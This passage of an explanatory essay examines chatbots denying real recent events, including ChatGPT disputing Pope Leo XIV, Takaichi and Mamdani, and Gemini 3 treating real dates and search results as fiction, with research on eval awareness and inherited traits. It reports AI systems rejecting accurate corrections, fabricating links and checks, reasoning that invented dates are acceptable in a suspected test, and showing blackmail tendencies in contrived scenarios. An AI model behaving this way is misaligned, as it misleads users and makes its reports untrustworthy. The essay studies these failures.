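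Those details come from the life of Benedict XVI, who resigned in 2013, citing his failing strength, and lived in that monastery until he died. ChatGPT had evidently got the news of Leo's election from somewhere, perhaps a search, but still treated Francis as living. It invented a retirement for Francis, based on Benedict's, that explained how a living pope could have a successor. This made its answer consistent, unlike Meta AI's contradictory statements about the presidency, and a reader who knew only that there was a new pope might well have believed it.

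After a web search made ChatGPT concede that Leo existed, the journalist asked why it had earlier denied this. It replied that it had first relied on its built-in knowledge and then used live web search, so "the difference comes down to timing". That fits what happened and explains why ChatGPT didn't know about Leo, but it doesn't explain the more important error, which was telling people he had never existed.

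That day, Claude and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek also denied that Leo existed, while Perplexity and Google's Gemini identified him immediately. The journalist didn't quote any of these four answers, so their wording can't be compared with ChatGPT's. A study by public broadcasters also found AI assistants naming Francis as pope, so his colleagues were not the only people to get outdated answers.

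He blamed the denials on GPT-4, but any of them could have come from GPT-5 if no search ran. He assumed that GPT-5, released after Leo's election, must have information about him, but OpenAI gives GPT-5 a cutoff before even Trump's election. GPT-5.1 has the same cutoff, according to Koog's *GPT5_1*, a page of documentation for programmers, so a customer could have moved to the newer model without getting any more recent stored news.

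Even a table of cutoffs can mislead, because one name may cover several versions of a model. TechTarget lists GPT-4 with a release date of March 14, 2023 and a cutoff of April 2023, which is impossible for a single version. The cutoff presumably belongs to a later version with the same name.

The hardest denial of Leo came in February 2026, when a columnist for The Irish Times wanted a joke present for a devout relative. She gave ChatGPT a photograph of the relative with her husband and asked it to replace the husband with the pope. ChatGPT produced a contented-looking man in robes and a mitre who was not Leo. The conversation then went as follows:

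1. The columnist pointed out that this was the wrong man. ChatGPT agreed, but added in bold type that there was no Pope Leo XIV. The latest Leo was Leo XIII, and it asked whether she would like him in the picture.
2. She told it that Leo XIV was the current pope. It corrected her "gently but clearly", named Francis and said that no Leo XIV had ever existed.
3. She wrote in capital letters that Francis was dead and added that he had died in 2025. ChatGPT replied that this had not happened "in verified real-world history" and that it could not "generate or present false real-world facts as if they were real."

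The Irish Times exchange shows one chatbot rejecting corrections more firmly as a conversation went on, which the October replies don't show because they came from separate conversations. Each correction gave ChatGPT more accurate information and drew a firmer rejection. By the end, ChatGPT was responding as though the columnist had asked it to help deceive someone, and it refused on principle instead of disputing a fact.

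The principle is reasonable in other settings, such as when someone wants a fake news photograph. Here it made little sense even on ChatGPT's assumptions, since the picture was a family joke and ChatGPT had already put one pope into it. There is also no sign that it had verified anything before mentioning "verified real-world history". A request to edit a photograph may be less likely to trigger a web search than a question about the news, though it's unclear from the column whether search was available. A teenager in the house later took over and got Leo into the photograph, but the columnist doesn't say how.

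### The prime minister of Japan

The longest published denial about an officeholder is in In That Howling Infinite's *Diligent chatbot unearths fool's gold*, by the same blogger who later argued with ChatGPT about Maduro. It is one user's record, again without the model version or search setting, and it isn't quite complete. ChatGPT refers to an "earlier line" from the writer that isn't in the post, and it once quotes the writer as saying that Takaichi was "rejected" where the published message has "re-elected", perhaps because the writer corrected a typo. But the disputed facts are easy to check. The Prime Minister's Office of Japan, in *Courtesy Call from Anthropic CEO Amodei* (2025), recorded Takaichi receiving a visitor as prime minister on October 29, 2025, and New Left Review's *Nagatachō Bubble* describes her "resounding win" in the snap election that followed.

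In March 2026, after a friend shared a Facebook post, the blogger asked ChatGPT whether Japan had banned Israeli tourists. ChatGPT said no, as the blogger expected. The blogger then pasted in the post, which attributed the ban to "Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's government". ChatGPT called the story almost certainly false and listed Takaichi's title as one of the "telltale errors" in it.

The dubious story contained a true fact, which ChatGPT used as evidence against it. Its doubts about the ban were useful, and its other reasons, such as the lack of credible reports, didn't depend on who was prime minister. But a user who knew nothing about Japanese politics would have been misled about who was prime minister, even while rightly doubting the ban.

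When the blogger objected, ChatGPT repeated that Takaichi had "never held the premiership". The blogger posted three screenshots of news coverage. ChatGPT rejected them all:

- A BBC profile dated the day after Takaichi took office had appeared "implausibly fast", and its description of her as "drum-playing, Thatcher-loving" didn't sound like the BBC. News organisations routinely prepare profiles of likely leaders in advance.
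- A Bloomberg video about her meeting with Trump depended on her being prime minister. ChatGPT called this the "keystone" and argued that without it "the whole arch collapses".
- A page from the Japanese news agency Kyodo looked more convincing, but now there were three sources, and together they created an "illusory consensus".

The last objection made further evidence useless. ChatGPT had dismissed the Bloomberg clip partly because other sources would have reported a real event. When the blogger produced a report from another source, ChatGPT treated the agreement between the two as a sign of a sophisticated hoax.

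ChatGPT then recommended searching for "Japan prime minister 2026" and promised an answer "in under 10 seconds", but there is no sign that it ran the search itself. The blogger pretended to give in and asked who the prime minister was. ChatGPT named Takaichi's predecessor, Shigeru Ishiba, and correctly added that he had taken office in October 2024.

The next exchange shows most clearly that ChatGPT was responding to how well a claim fitted what it had learned, more than to the evidence for it. The blogger mentioned that Trump's remark about Pearl Harbor, made during the meeting with Takaichi, had been front-page news and that broadcasters had accompanied it with clips from the comedy *Fawlty Towers*. ChatGPT accepted this at once, with no article or screenshot, because it fitted its picture of Trump. It wrote "I'll concede the point" and said the remark "does ring true". Yet the meeting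 was as recent as anything else in the argument, and the blogger had offered far better evidence that Takaichi was prime minister, a claim ChatGPT rejected because it conflicted with its picture of Japan.

The blogger next pasted in an answer from Google's AI search, which named Takaichi as prime minister and explained that any chatbot saying otherwise had outdated information. ChatGPT called the answer a "textbook case of AI confidently assembling a reality that doesn't exist". When the blogger asked what had really happened, ChatGPT wrote a new account of the Pearl Harbor remark that left Takaichi out and repeated the detail about *Fawlty Towers* that the blogger had given it.

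A few weeks later, the blogger asked ChatGPT whether it had changed its answer, and it still named Ishiba as prime minister. It now ranked the evidence, with government websites and news agencies at the top and screenshots near the bottom. On April 21, the blogger posted another screenshot, of Takaichi's entry in *Time* magazine's list of the year's most influential people, and ChatGPT changed its answer. "This is where I need to correct myself, not you," it wrote, explaining that the *Time* entry was "far harder to fake convincingly at scale".

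That reason doesn't hold up, because a picture of a magazine page is no harder to fake than a picture of a BBC page, and by ChatGPT's own ranking it was poor evidence. The accumulated screenshots may have changed ChatGPT's answer, OpenAI may have changed the model in the intervening weeks, or ChatGPT may simply have answered differently on another attempt. It's impossible to tell from the transcript which of these happened.

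A later training cutoff would probably have helped. The technology magazine Stuff gives a cutoff of December 1, 2025 for GPT-5.5, which would leave about six weeks of text written while Takaichi was in office. ChatGPT repeatedly chose Ishiba, which suggests that its model's training text included little or nothing from those weeks.

In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned an account tied to Chinese law enforcement whose user had tried to use ChatGPT to undermine support for Japanese Prime Minister Takaichi, according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026). OpenAI's staff therefore knew who governed Japan, but weeks later ChatGPT was calling Takaichi a "near-miss" candidate for the job.

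### The mayor of New York

Conceding that it was wrong about Takaichi didn't make ChatGPT more careful about other recent changes. On the same day, it began to deny Maduro's capture, according to the blog In That Howling Infinite. When the blogger reminded it how long it had taken to accept Takaichi, ChatGPT answered that her rise had been "incremental, ambiguous" and therefore easy to understate, while the seizure of a president would be impossible to miss. In March, it had argued the opposite about Takaichi, calling a first female prime minister "epochal" and claiming that the supposed absence of worldwide coverage proved Japan didn't have one.

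The following day, the blogger found a similar complaint by Abe Gurko, who blogs for the Times of Israel. On April 22, Gurko was using ChatGPT to edit an essay that mentioned Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. ChatGPT told him that the mayor was Eric Adams. Gurko replied that Mamdani had taken office on January 1, and ChatGPT again said he was wrong.

In this case, ChatGPT could have inferred from the date Gurko gave it that Adams's term had ended. New York elects its mayor every four years, and Adams had begun his term in January 2022. He might have won another, so a careful answer would have been that an election must have taken place but that ChatGPT had no information about the result.

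Gurko paraphrases most of the conversation, so its exact course is uncertain. He says that ChatGPT eventually admitted, "half-heartedly", that he was right. He then wrote an essay about the quarrel, had Claude edit it and showed the result to ChatGPT. ChatGPT flagged Mamdani's title as "factually incorrect", named Adams again and warned, "You cannot publish this as written." Following that advice would have put an error into a correct article. Gurko doesn't say whether this happened in the same conversation. If he had started a new one, ChatGPT might have had no record of its earlier admission.

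When the writer of In That Howling Infinite pasted Gurko's essay into the conversation about Maduro, ChatGPT sided with the chatbot. It wrote that Gurko was "very likely wrong on the core fact" and that "even Claude (or the second pass)" had flagged the same problem. But ChatGPT had misread the essay. The warning at the end had come from ChatGPT itself, so it cited its own earlier mistake as a second opinion.

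In the same reply, it described the real problem quite well, writing that a chatbot that insisted Adams was the mayor was "defaulting to its last stable map of the world". It also drafted a more modest answer, in which the chatbot would say it might be mistaken and ask for a source. But it still treated Adams as the mayor.

On May 22, when Mamdani had been mayor for almost five months, the blogger asked ChatGPT whether it had changed its mind about him. ChatGPT replied "Yes" and said that it should not have stated so categorically that he wasn't mayor. In its next message, it said it had "overcorrected" by implying that it had evidence for reversing its position when it had none. This hedged answer would have been appropriate at the start, but ChatGPT had apparently still not looked him up.

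## Why did Gemini 3 treat the current year and its own search results as fiction?

Google's Gemini 3, released on November 18, 2025, sometimes treated the date in its system prompt and accurate results from its own web searches as fiction. A web search would probably have ended most of ChatGPT's arguments about who held which office, but it didn't always correct Gemini 3. Many users wouldn't have noticed the problem, because the answers were usually reasonable and the doubts appeared only in the reasoning trace.

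### Karpathy's argument about the year

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who co-founded OpenAI, got access to Gemini 3 a day before its release. He told it that the date was November 17, 2025. Gemini 3 insisted that the year was 2024 and, as Karpathy wrote on X, "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it".

Karpathy gave Gemini 3 news articles, images, Wikipedia entries and Google image search results, and it accused him of using generative AI to produce them. It listed "dead giveaways" in the Wikipedia entries, which were real, and cited tiny details in the image thumbnails as signs of a fake. Neither Karpathy's post nor TechCrunch's report of November 20 specifies the details. They may have resembled the missing spaces that ChatGPT cited as evidence that a genuine BBC article about Maduro was fake.

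Karpathy then realised that he had left the Google Search tool off. When he turned it on, Gemini 3 searched and changed its answer, writing, "My internal clock was wrong." It confirmed headlines he had shown it earlier, including ones about Warren Buffett's investment in Google's parent company and a delay to the game *Grand Theft Auto VI*. It apologised for "gaslighting you when you were the one telling the truth the whole time". It also exclaimed over news that he apparently hadn't mentioned, such as the Philadelphia Eagles' Super Bowl win in February 2025.

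The search tool returned the same headlines that the user had already shown Gemini 3. A model has a fair reason to give search results more weight, since a user can paste in anything. But that doesn't justify Gemini 3's earlier claim to have found forgeries. Without a search, it could have said that it had no way to check the date.

Karpathy suspected that Google had given him an earlier version with a "stale system prompt". He didn't say what the prompt contained, but if it gave an old date, Gemini 3's error is easier to excuse, because he was contradicting information from its developer. An old prompt can't explain what other users saw after the release, when the prompt gave the right date.

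### A newsletter edited as fiction

Alice Blair used Gemini 3 to edit her nonfiction newsletter about recent events in AI. The system prompt gave the date as November 18, 2025. In its reasoning, Gemini 3 treated her text as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date", to be edited for "flow, clarity, and internal consistency". It called November 18 the prompt's "implied future date" and contrasted it with "real-world" papers from 2023 and 2024. It also placed GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August, in an "imagined future".

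Blair then received the editing suggestions that she had asked for, without a hint that Gemini 3 had classed her newsletter as fiction.

The Stanford group's small model could repeat the year in its system prompt but still write as if it were an earlier year. Gemini 3, by contrast, explicitly noted the conflict between the stated date and its training in its trace, then resolved it by treating the date as part of a story. Putting the date in the prompt therefore didn't have the effect Google presumably intended.

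Blair also found that Gemini 3 suspected it was being tested, and it often put the chance that it was in a simulated environment above 99%. During a casual coding task that needed no web search, she asked how likely it was that the conversation was an evaluation, and the answers ranged from 10% to 65%. These figures need caution because the question itself suggests a possible evaluation and the answers varied so widely. More tellingly, Gemini 3 often ran searches to find out whether it was in a simulation and became more convinced that it was after seeing the results. Another user reported that Gemini 3 doubted the date in a substantial fraction of his sessions in Cursor, a code editor, and sometimes doubted the search results too.

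Real news can raise a model's estimate that it is in a staged test. Suppose the model starts out treating a staged test as 99 times as likely as a real conversation in late 2025. A carefully staged test would include realistic news from that period, so finding such news fits both possibilities about equally well and leaves the odds at 99 to 1. If the news also seems far-fetched by the standards of 2024, it may fit the staged test better, which would raise the odds of a test further. More searching can't fix this as long as the starting assumption stays in place.

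Gemini 3's mistake was to treat a date later than its training text as unlikely to be real. The public uses a model only after its training cutoff, so such dates are normal for any released model.

### "Who leads the Department of War?"

In February 2026, a user asked Gemini 3 Pro who led the Department of War. The United States had no department by that name from 1947 until September 2025, when President Trump revived it for the Defense Department. A model whose information stopped before then could mistake the question for one about history or treat it as having a false premise. Gemini 3 Pro nevertheless correctly answered that "Secretary of War Pete Hegseth" led the department, and added a short explanation.

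The reasoning behind this answer was much less certain. Gemini 3 Pro had search results, but it put the word "news" in quotation marks and cited "red flags" in snippets from Ocean State Media and SpaceForce.mil. It pointed to the snippets' 2026 dates and their mentions of a second Trump term with JD Vance as vice president, and wrote, "That screams alternate reality or satire to me."

SpaceForce.mil is the website of a branch of the American military, so it is about as good a source as there is on who runs that military. Gemini 3's two objections to the snippets were about what they reported and when, not about the quality of the source.

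Gemini 3 Pro's claim that a second Trump term was invented is also hard to blame on the training cutoff. According to TechCrunch, the model's training data ran through 2024. Trump won the election, with Vance as his running mate, in November of that year, so the model probably had some record of the result. The last few months before a cutoff tend to be thinly covered, which may be why a much larger body of earlier writing about an undecided election outweighed it.

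The same user found similar doubts in the reasoning behind other questions:

- Asked which language models were the most advanced, Gemini 3 Pro described GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 as "future" models and the search results as full of "hypothetical scenarios". Both models had been released.
- A question about the vice president hosting *The Charlie Kirk Show* from the White House brought up search results that it called "almost certainly simulated". It listed Trump's victory, Vance's vice presidency and Kirk's assassination as parts of one "counterfactual scenario".
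- Asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, it considered whether the system clock was wrong or whether the user wanted predictions. It then worked on the assumption that the user wanted a "future forecast" presented as current news.

In the second example, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that it appeared to be undergoing a test and cited the prompt's "current time" of February 12, 2026 as support. The date should have explained why the news looked unfamiliar, but the model treated it as further evidence that someone had made the news up.

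### Right answers for the wrong reason

When ChatGPT answered that Maduro was free or that Leo XIV did not exist, users could see the false claim and dispute it. Gemini 3 Pro gave the user a true answer about Hegseth but treated it as satire in its reasoning, so this wasn't a denial as defined for the other cases. The model used the search results as if they were the premise of a game. Its reasoning about the Kirk show included a plan to answer from the supplied data as "current reality" and add a disclaimer "only if necessary".

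The user who collected these examples said that Gemini 3 Pro nearly always reached a reasonable answer, which is clearly better for the person asking than a denial. But it took a lot of time and many tokens, the small chunks of text that a model processes and developers pay for. The model argued at length about whether the year was real, even when one search result could settle the user's question.

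The harm to reliability is harder to see. An editor who takes a newsletter for fiction will check that it is consistent but may not check its facts. Blair's newsletter was about real events, so a factual error that fitted the rest of the text could have passed. Similarly, a model that treats its answer as a forecast may fill a list of recent events with ones that were only scheduled. For the question about 2026, Gemini 3 Pro had searched for scheduled events and planned to list them alongside events it presented as having happened.

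Google DeepMind's *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware* illustrates how treating a situation as fiction can lead to dishonesty. In one artificial test of ethical behaviour, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that it could "just invent plausible dates since this is a simulation". Gemini was right that the situation was artificial, but it was still supposed to behave honestly. In a real task, the same reasoning would give the user false dates.

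A user of Antigravity, Google's coding program, may have run into a similar problem in 2026. The user's post on Google's developer forum, *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, says that Gemini was helping convert a website to another format when it offered to add links supporting statements about a war. None of the links worked, because Gemini had made them up. It then explained why it thought 2026 was in the future. The ordinary Gemini app gave the same user several good, current links. The post doesn't say which version of Gemini was involved or whether the coding program had run a search, so the mistaken year may not be the only cause. But here the confusion affected the output as well as the reasoning, and the user might have published false references without checking them.

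The traces that Blair and the February user quoted are summaries, which Google shows in place of the model's full reasoning, so phrases such as "screams alternate reality" may have come from the summary. But summarising probably didn't create the suspicion itself, because Google DeepMind's researchers had access to Gemini's full reasoning in their ethics tests and found the same habit of calling a situation a simulation. They suggested that Gemini "might just be unusually inclined" to read artificial situations as puzzles or role-play. They couldn't compare it directly with Claude or ChatGPT because they had only summaries of those models' reasoning.

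### Did too much testing cause it?

Blair suspected that the cause was reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks, gets a score for each attempt and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Many of these tasks are artificial, and a model that has practised on enough of them could start treating every prompt as another exercise. Blair added that this habit might have raised Gemini 3's test scores, which would have given Google no reason to remove it.

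The idea fits Gemini 3's repeated remarks about tests and its behaviour when it lacked an answer. On a test of factual knowledge run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, Gemini 3 Pro answered 53% of questions correctly, more than any earlier model. When it didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one 88% of the time instead of declining, compared with 51% for GPT-5.1 and 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Guessing can't lower the score on a test that doesn't penalise errors. If such tests shaped the model, they may have trained it to answer even when it treated the question as fiction.

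But Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* reports an experiment that counts against reinforcement learning as the main cause. The researchers took Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash after their initial training on a large body of text and gave them only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a stage before reinforcement learning in which a model learns to imitate example responses. They were surprised to find that these models behaved very similarly to the released versions, which had also gone through reinforcement learning, on a range of tests, including one that measured how often a model noticed that it was being evaluated.

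They cautioned that the finding might not apply to other companies' models or later versions of Gemini. They didn't test Gemini 3 Pro, the model in the complaints. One reader suggested a less flattering interpretation, that Google's reinforcement learning for safety might be ineffective.

A more basic reason not to dismiss Blair's explanation is that Gemini 3 Pro could have picked up the suspicion from an earlier model's examples. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the example reasoning that Google used in the supervised stage came from other reasoning models, not from human writers. Companies usually train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which could have made an earlier model suspicious. Gemini 3 Pro would then show the habit before any reinforcement learning of its own.

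### A trait passed from model to model

In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, Google DeepMind researchers later tested Gemini for what they call "date confusion", using 800 prompts that asked it to summarise documents dated 2026. They list date confusion among three "hereditary traits" that Gemini has and other models do not. The other two are negative emotion and a readiness to resort to blackmail in a contrived test scenario.

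To find the source of the date confusion, the researchers took Gemini 3 Flash as it was after its initial training and fine-tuned it on 10,000 prompts from the training set of Olmo 3, an open model that doesn't have the trait. They varied the source of the responses. The confusion appeared with responses by Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it didn't persist with responses from Olmo's training set or from two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. The underlying model and the prompts were the same each time, so the responses must have caused most of the difference.

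When the researchers mixed the two sets of responses at random, the new model became steadily more confused about dates as Gemini's share rose. Using Gemini's responses for the prompts that mentioned dates, a small part of the total, and Olmo's for the rest was enough to produce the confusion. Using Olmo's responses for the prompts that mentioned dates and Gemini's for the rest prevented it.

The researchers deleted Gemini's responses to prompts that mention dates, but this had almost no effect. Nothing replaced the deleted examples, and the model seems to have learned how to handle dates from the rest of Gemini's responses. The fix required replacing the deleted examples with good ones about dates.

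This result bears on another explanation, that Gemini has something like a disordered personality. One reviewer wrote that it had many personality disorders and that paranoia "does not go anywhere good". Another example that could support this diagnosis comes from the AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents work on tasks together. There, the older Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that it had "irrefutable proof of a hostile, intelligent adversary" interfering with its surroundings. The date confusion returned after deletion, which suggests, as the researchers concluded, that it fits a broader pattern in how Gemini responds. But they also found that the three traits spread in different ways. Blackmail, for example, came with many more kinds of Gemini response than date confusion did. They therefore thought it unlikely that a single quality of "Gemini-ness" caused all three. A disordered personality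 may be a fair description of the behaviour, but it doesn't explain what caused any part of it.

Gemini 3 may also have overfitted, meaning that it learned its training material too closely and applied it where it didn't belong. Some of that material may have come from AI tests. Test makers often put a special code in their documents so that developers can exclude them from training data. Google reportedly filters for the tests' contents instead of the code, so a document that discusses a test without reproducing it could remain in the data. A model trained on many such documents might be quick to conclude that it was being tested. However, the experiment with Gemini 3 Flash makes it unlikely that the initial training text alone caused the date confusion. The model had already been trained on all of that text before the researchers fine-tuned it, yet it didn't show the trait when they fine-tuned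 it on Olmo's responses.

After the February examples appeared, a reader wondered whether the suspicion was a side effect of protecting Gemini from prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document for a model to obey. Attackers often try to convince the model that it is in an unusual situation, so a developer might train it to resist strange claims. This could explain why Gemini 3 distrusted pasted articles and search results, both of which could carry an attack. It explains less well why Gemini 3 distrusted the date in its system prompt, which normally comes from the developer and which a well-defended model ought to trust most. A model can also refuse to follow instructions in a web page without concluding that the news on the page is false. Nobody seems to have tested the reader's idea.

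The researchers' experiments support a narrower explanation than any of these, which is that Gemini learned to treat later dates as unreal largely from examples that another Gemini model had written. This explains how the trait passes from one model to the next, but not how it began.

Gemini 2.5 had also got the current year wrong. In April 2025, a user posted *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* on Google's developer forum. While reading a program's output, the model had noted in its reasoning that the dates were "far in the future" and blamed the clock on the user's computer. When the user asked about this, it apologised, called its assessment a complete error and then wrote that April 3, 2025 was "only about a year from now". In another post, *Gemini 2.5 Web browsing cutoff of June 20, 2024?*, the model claimed to have checked the New York Times, the Associated Press and a website that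 gives the time, and to have found that all of them showed the date as June 20, 2024. It also cited its failure to open a link from "the future" as support. If Gemini 2.5 ran those checks, it misread the results, but it may have made up the checks, as Grok may have done with its searches for official statements about Kirk.

The trait may not be unique to Google's models. A reader of the researchers' post tried some open-weight models and found that Google's Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 showed doubt about dates, but not much more than Qwen3.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The test was brief and the models fairly small, but the result casts some doubt on the claim that other models don't have the trait.

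### What Google has said, and what later models do

TechCrunch's report contains no comment from Google on Karpathy's exchange. Readers of the February examples asked whether Google's safety researchers had known about the problem and, if so, why the company hadn't listed it as a limitation at the model's release.

Google tested Gemini 3 Pro for situational awareness, which the safety report published with the model in November 2025 describes as the "ability to work out and use relevant details of its deployment setting". The model solved 3 of the 11 challenges, but these were not designed to check whether it accepted the current year. In one, for example, it had to notice that its settings limited the length of its output and then change them.

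The same report rated 99.98% of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning traces as comprehensible and 99.85% as informative about the answer. These ratings measure whether a person can follow the reasoning. The trace about Hegseth was easy to follow, even though it wrongly treated the real world as fictional.

Google's clearest statement on the problem, apart from advice to developers about stating the date in their prompts, is its June 2026 research on date confusion. The research acknowledges and measures the problem, and describes a method that reduced it in an experiment. But it is an informal update from a research team and doesn't announce any product change. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026), by two leaders of the company's safety work, lists the study among their projects and says that the team works closely with the Gemini developers to get its results into the products.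 It doesn't say whether the results of this study had been used in any product.

The June study also shows that the problem outlasted Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose responses passed the trait to another model, scored higher for date confusion than that model did. A smaller model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, may have a milder form of the same fault. A developer who used it to tidy up speech transcripts reported on Google's developer forum that it changed Claude Sonnet 5 to Sonnet 3.5 and Opus 4 to Opus 3. It made these changes without disputing that the newer versions existed, so anyone who read only the tidied transcript would have had no sign of them.

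There seems to be no comparable published test of Gemini 3.5 or Gemini 4, but the conditions for the problem still existed in at least one of them. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash on May 19, 2026 with a knowledge cutoff of January 2025, a gap of sixteen months, according to *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* (2026), a comparison by an independent website. The same comparison lists a gap of less than five months for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April. With a longer gap, far more of the events people ask about are later than anything in the model's training data, though the gap alone doesn't make a model treat the news as fiction.

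## How common is this beyond the shared screenshots?

No published study seems to have set out to measure how often chatbots deny real events. The closest figure comes from an experiment on conspiracy theories, in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro denied that Charlie Kirk had been murdered in roughly 3% of conversations. Larger studies count errors about the news in general, and an unknown share of those errors are denials.

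Screenshots can't show how common these denials are because they leave out the total number of conversations in which one could have appeared. Suppose that 1 answer in 1,000 is a denial and that a million people ask about an event on the day it happens. About 1,000 of them will see a denial. If 1 in 100 of those people posts it, ten screenshots will circulate, enough for a news story. If 1 answer in 10 is a denial, 100,000 people will see one, but the news story may quote the same few screenshots.

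Journalists' own tests include a known number of answers, but a very small one. In Wired's test after the capture of Nicolás Maduro, two of the four chatbots denied that it had happened. Even if all four had the same underlying rate of denial, that result would be compatible with any rate from about 7% to 93%.

### The broadcasters' study

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran a much larger test with the BBC. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public media organisations in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity between May 24 and June 10, 2025. The questions came from what audiences search for, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "Why did Justin Trudeau resign?"

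One broadcaster ran the test in two languages, so each chatbot could answer each question up to 23 times. Journalists rated 2,709 of the 2,760 possible answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. They looked at accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the chatbot had added opinions of its own. An accuracy problem counted as "significant" if it could materially mislead the reader.

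Forty-five percent of the answers had at least one significant problem, and 81% had at least a minor one. Sourcing was the most common significant problem, affecting 31% of answers, often because the cited page didn't support the claim. Significant accuracy problems, including inaccurate quotations, affected 20%. The 45% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often chatbots get the news wrong, since an answer that named the right pope could still be counted because of a bad link.

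The report calls outdated information one of the most common problems but gives no separate share for it. Its main examples are three answers about the pope, given in late May, about three weeks after Leo XIV's election. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as pope, though Copilot also gave the date of his death. None of them claimed that a real event was fabricated. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion guide to the errors, ChatGPT had cited a source that contained the correct name.

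The report doesn't give the number of answers that named Francis, but it was at least three and probably no more than about 35. The upper limit comes from the report's lists of the six questions that most often led to significant problems other than sourcing and the six that least often did. The lowest rate in the first list is 38%, and the highest in the second is 18%. The pope question is in neither list, so its rate should be between those two, or about 17 to 35 of up to 92 answers. Some of those answers probably had the right pope but lacked context or misquoted someone.

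Other answers were out of date in similar ways. ChatGPT described Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor after he had left office. When asked who had won Portugal's legislative elections, Copilot gave the 2024 result, although the country had voted again in May 2025. Gemini and ChatGPT both wrote about Donald Trump's re-election as a possibility, and Gemini did so while citing a White House page with the correct information. The answers about Trump come close to denial, but the guide classes them as errors of chronology.

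The EBU and the BBC did not count denials of real events separately, and their guide does not list them as a type of error. But the report quotes two such denials, both from Gemini in reply to "Why were NASA astronauts stuck in space?" The astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams had spent just over nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days because their spacecraft had malfunctioned. Gemini told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that NASA astronauts "have not been stuck in space" and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. It told the Portuguese broadcaster RTP that the idea was "a misconception", possibly due to films, minor delays or misinformation. It also told RTP, correctly, that no NASA astronauts were "currently stranded", since both had returned by then.

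Two denials in 2,709 answers is about 0.07%, which is a minimum because the report quotes only some of the errors. In its appendix, journalists found significant factual errors, excluding quotations, in 464 answers, or 17%. If they rated every denial as a significant error, the true share of denials is between 0.07% and 17%. That range is too wide to be of much use, but even the minimum would mean about 740 denials in a million answers. A million answers is plausible for a major event, because the EBU cites a survey of 48 countries in which 7% of people said they used AI assistants for news every week.

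Denials also occur unevenly, which a single overall rate doesn't show. Gemini answered the astronaut question at most 23 times, so its two denials amount to a rate of about 9%. Across all four chatbots, this question was among the six with the fewest significant problems. A chatbot can evidently deny events often on one subject while making few errors overall, and people who ask about that subject will find it much less reliable than the average suggests.

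Several features of the study probably kept denials down:

- The journalists asked each chatbot to use their own organisation's reporting where possible, which encouraged it to search.
- They started a new conversation for every question and didn't reply to the answer. The chatbots therefore never faced the kind of correction that set off the firmest denials of Pope Leo.
- The organisers chose the questions well in advance, so few of them concerned stories that were still breaking.

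The chatbots refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, a total that includes the extra local questions some broadcasters added. The EBU connects this with a finding by the misinformation monitor NewsGuard that chatbots left 31% of its news prompts unanswered in August 2024 and none a year later. A chatbot that rarely refuses gives more useful answers when its search works, but it is also more likely to give a wrong answer when the search fails.

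It's unclear how far the results apply to later products. The BBC had run a similar test on its own six months earlier. Between the two rounds, the share of answers in the BBC's sample with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with a significant accuracy problem fell from 31% to 25%. That smaller drop could be chance, because the BBC had only 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second. OpenAI had also changed the default model in the free version of ChatGPT, from GPT-4o during the study to GPT-5 by October 2025.

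The share of answers with significant accuracy problems also varied widely between broadcasters, from 8% to 40%. It was 29% for Germany's international broadcaster, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. The EBU warns against reading much into such comparisons, since each broadcaster rated only about 120 answers and some may have been stricter than others.

### Tests with true and false news

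Researchers could directly measure how common this error is by giving a model true claims about events after its training cutoff and counting how many it rejects. Several recent studies have done part of this.

*Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) mainly measures how often language models call real news articles fake. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 each labeled articles as real or fake, and the paper compares their error rates on real entertainment news and real hard news. But the articles come from an existing collection called GossipCop and aren't about events after the models' training cutoffs. A model may wrongly reject one because it is celebrity gossip, so the results are weak evidence of how it would treat a report of an election missing from its training data.

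*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) used events that are closer to what is needed. The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini about a set of events, dropped 12 that it reported reliable knowledge of, and kept eight that appeared to be new to it. They then tested it on 240 false claims and 40 true ones. The design is reasonable for studying whether a model can spot falsehoods, but 40 true claims are too few to detect a rare fault. Each true claim that the model rejects adds 2.5 percentage points to the rate, and a fault that affects 1 answer in 1,000 would usually not show up.

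The researchers also had the model label the basis for each verdict. Of its verdicts on the 240 false claims, it labeled 108 as having no reliable basis and 122 as needing only general knowledge. An example of the second kind is its verdict on a claim that the World Economic Forum implants microchips in people. These labels are self-reported, so they may not describe how the model really reached its verdicts. If they are accurate, it judged about half of the false claims by whether they sounded plausible. That works well for claims like the microchip one, but it could go badly wrong with a true claim that sounds absurd, such as the seizure of a foreign president by American troops.

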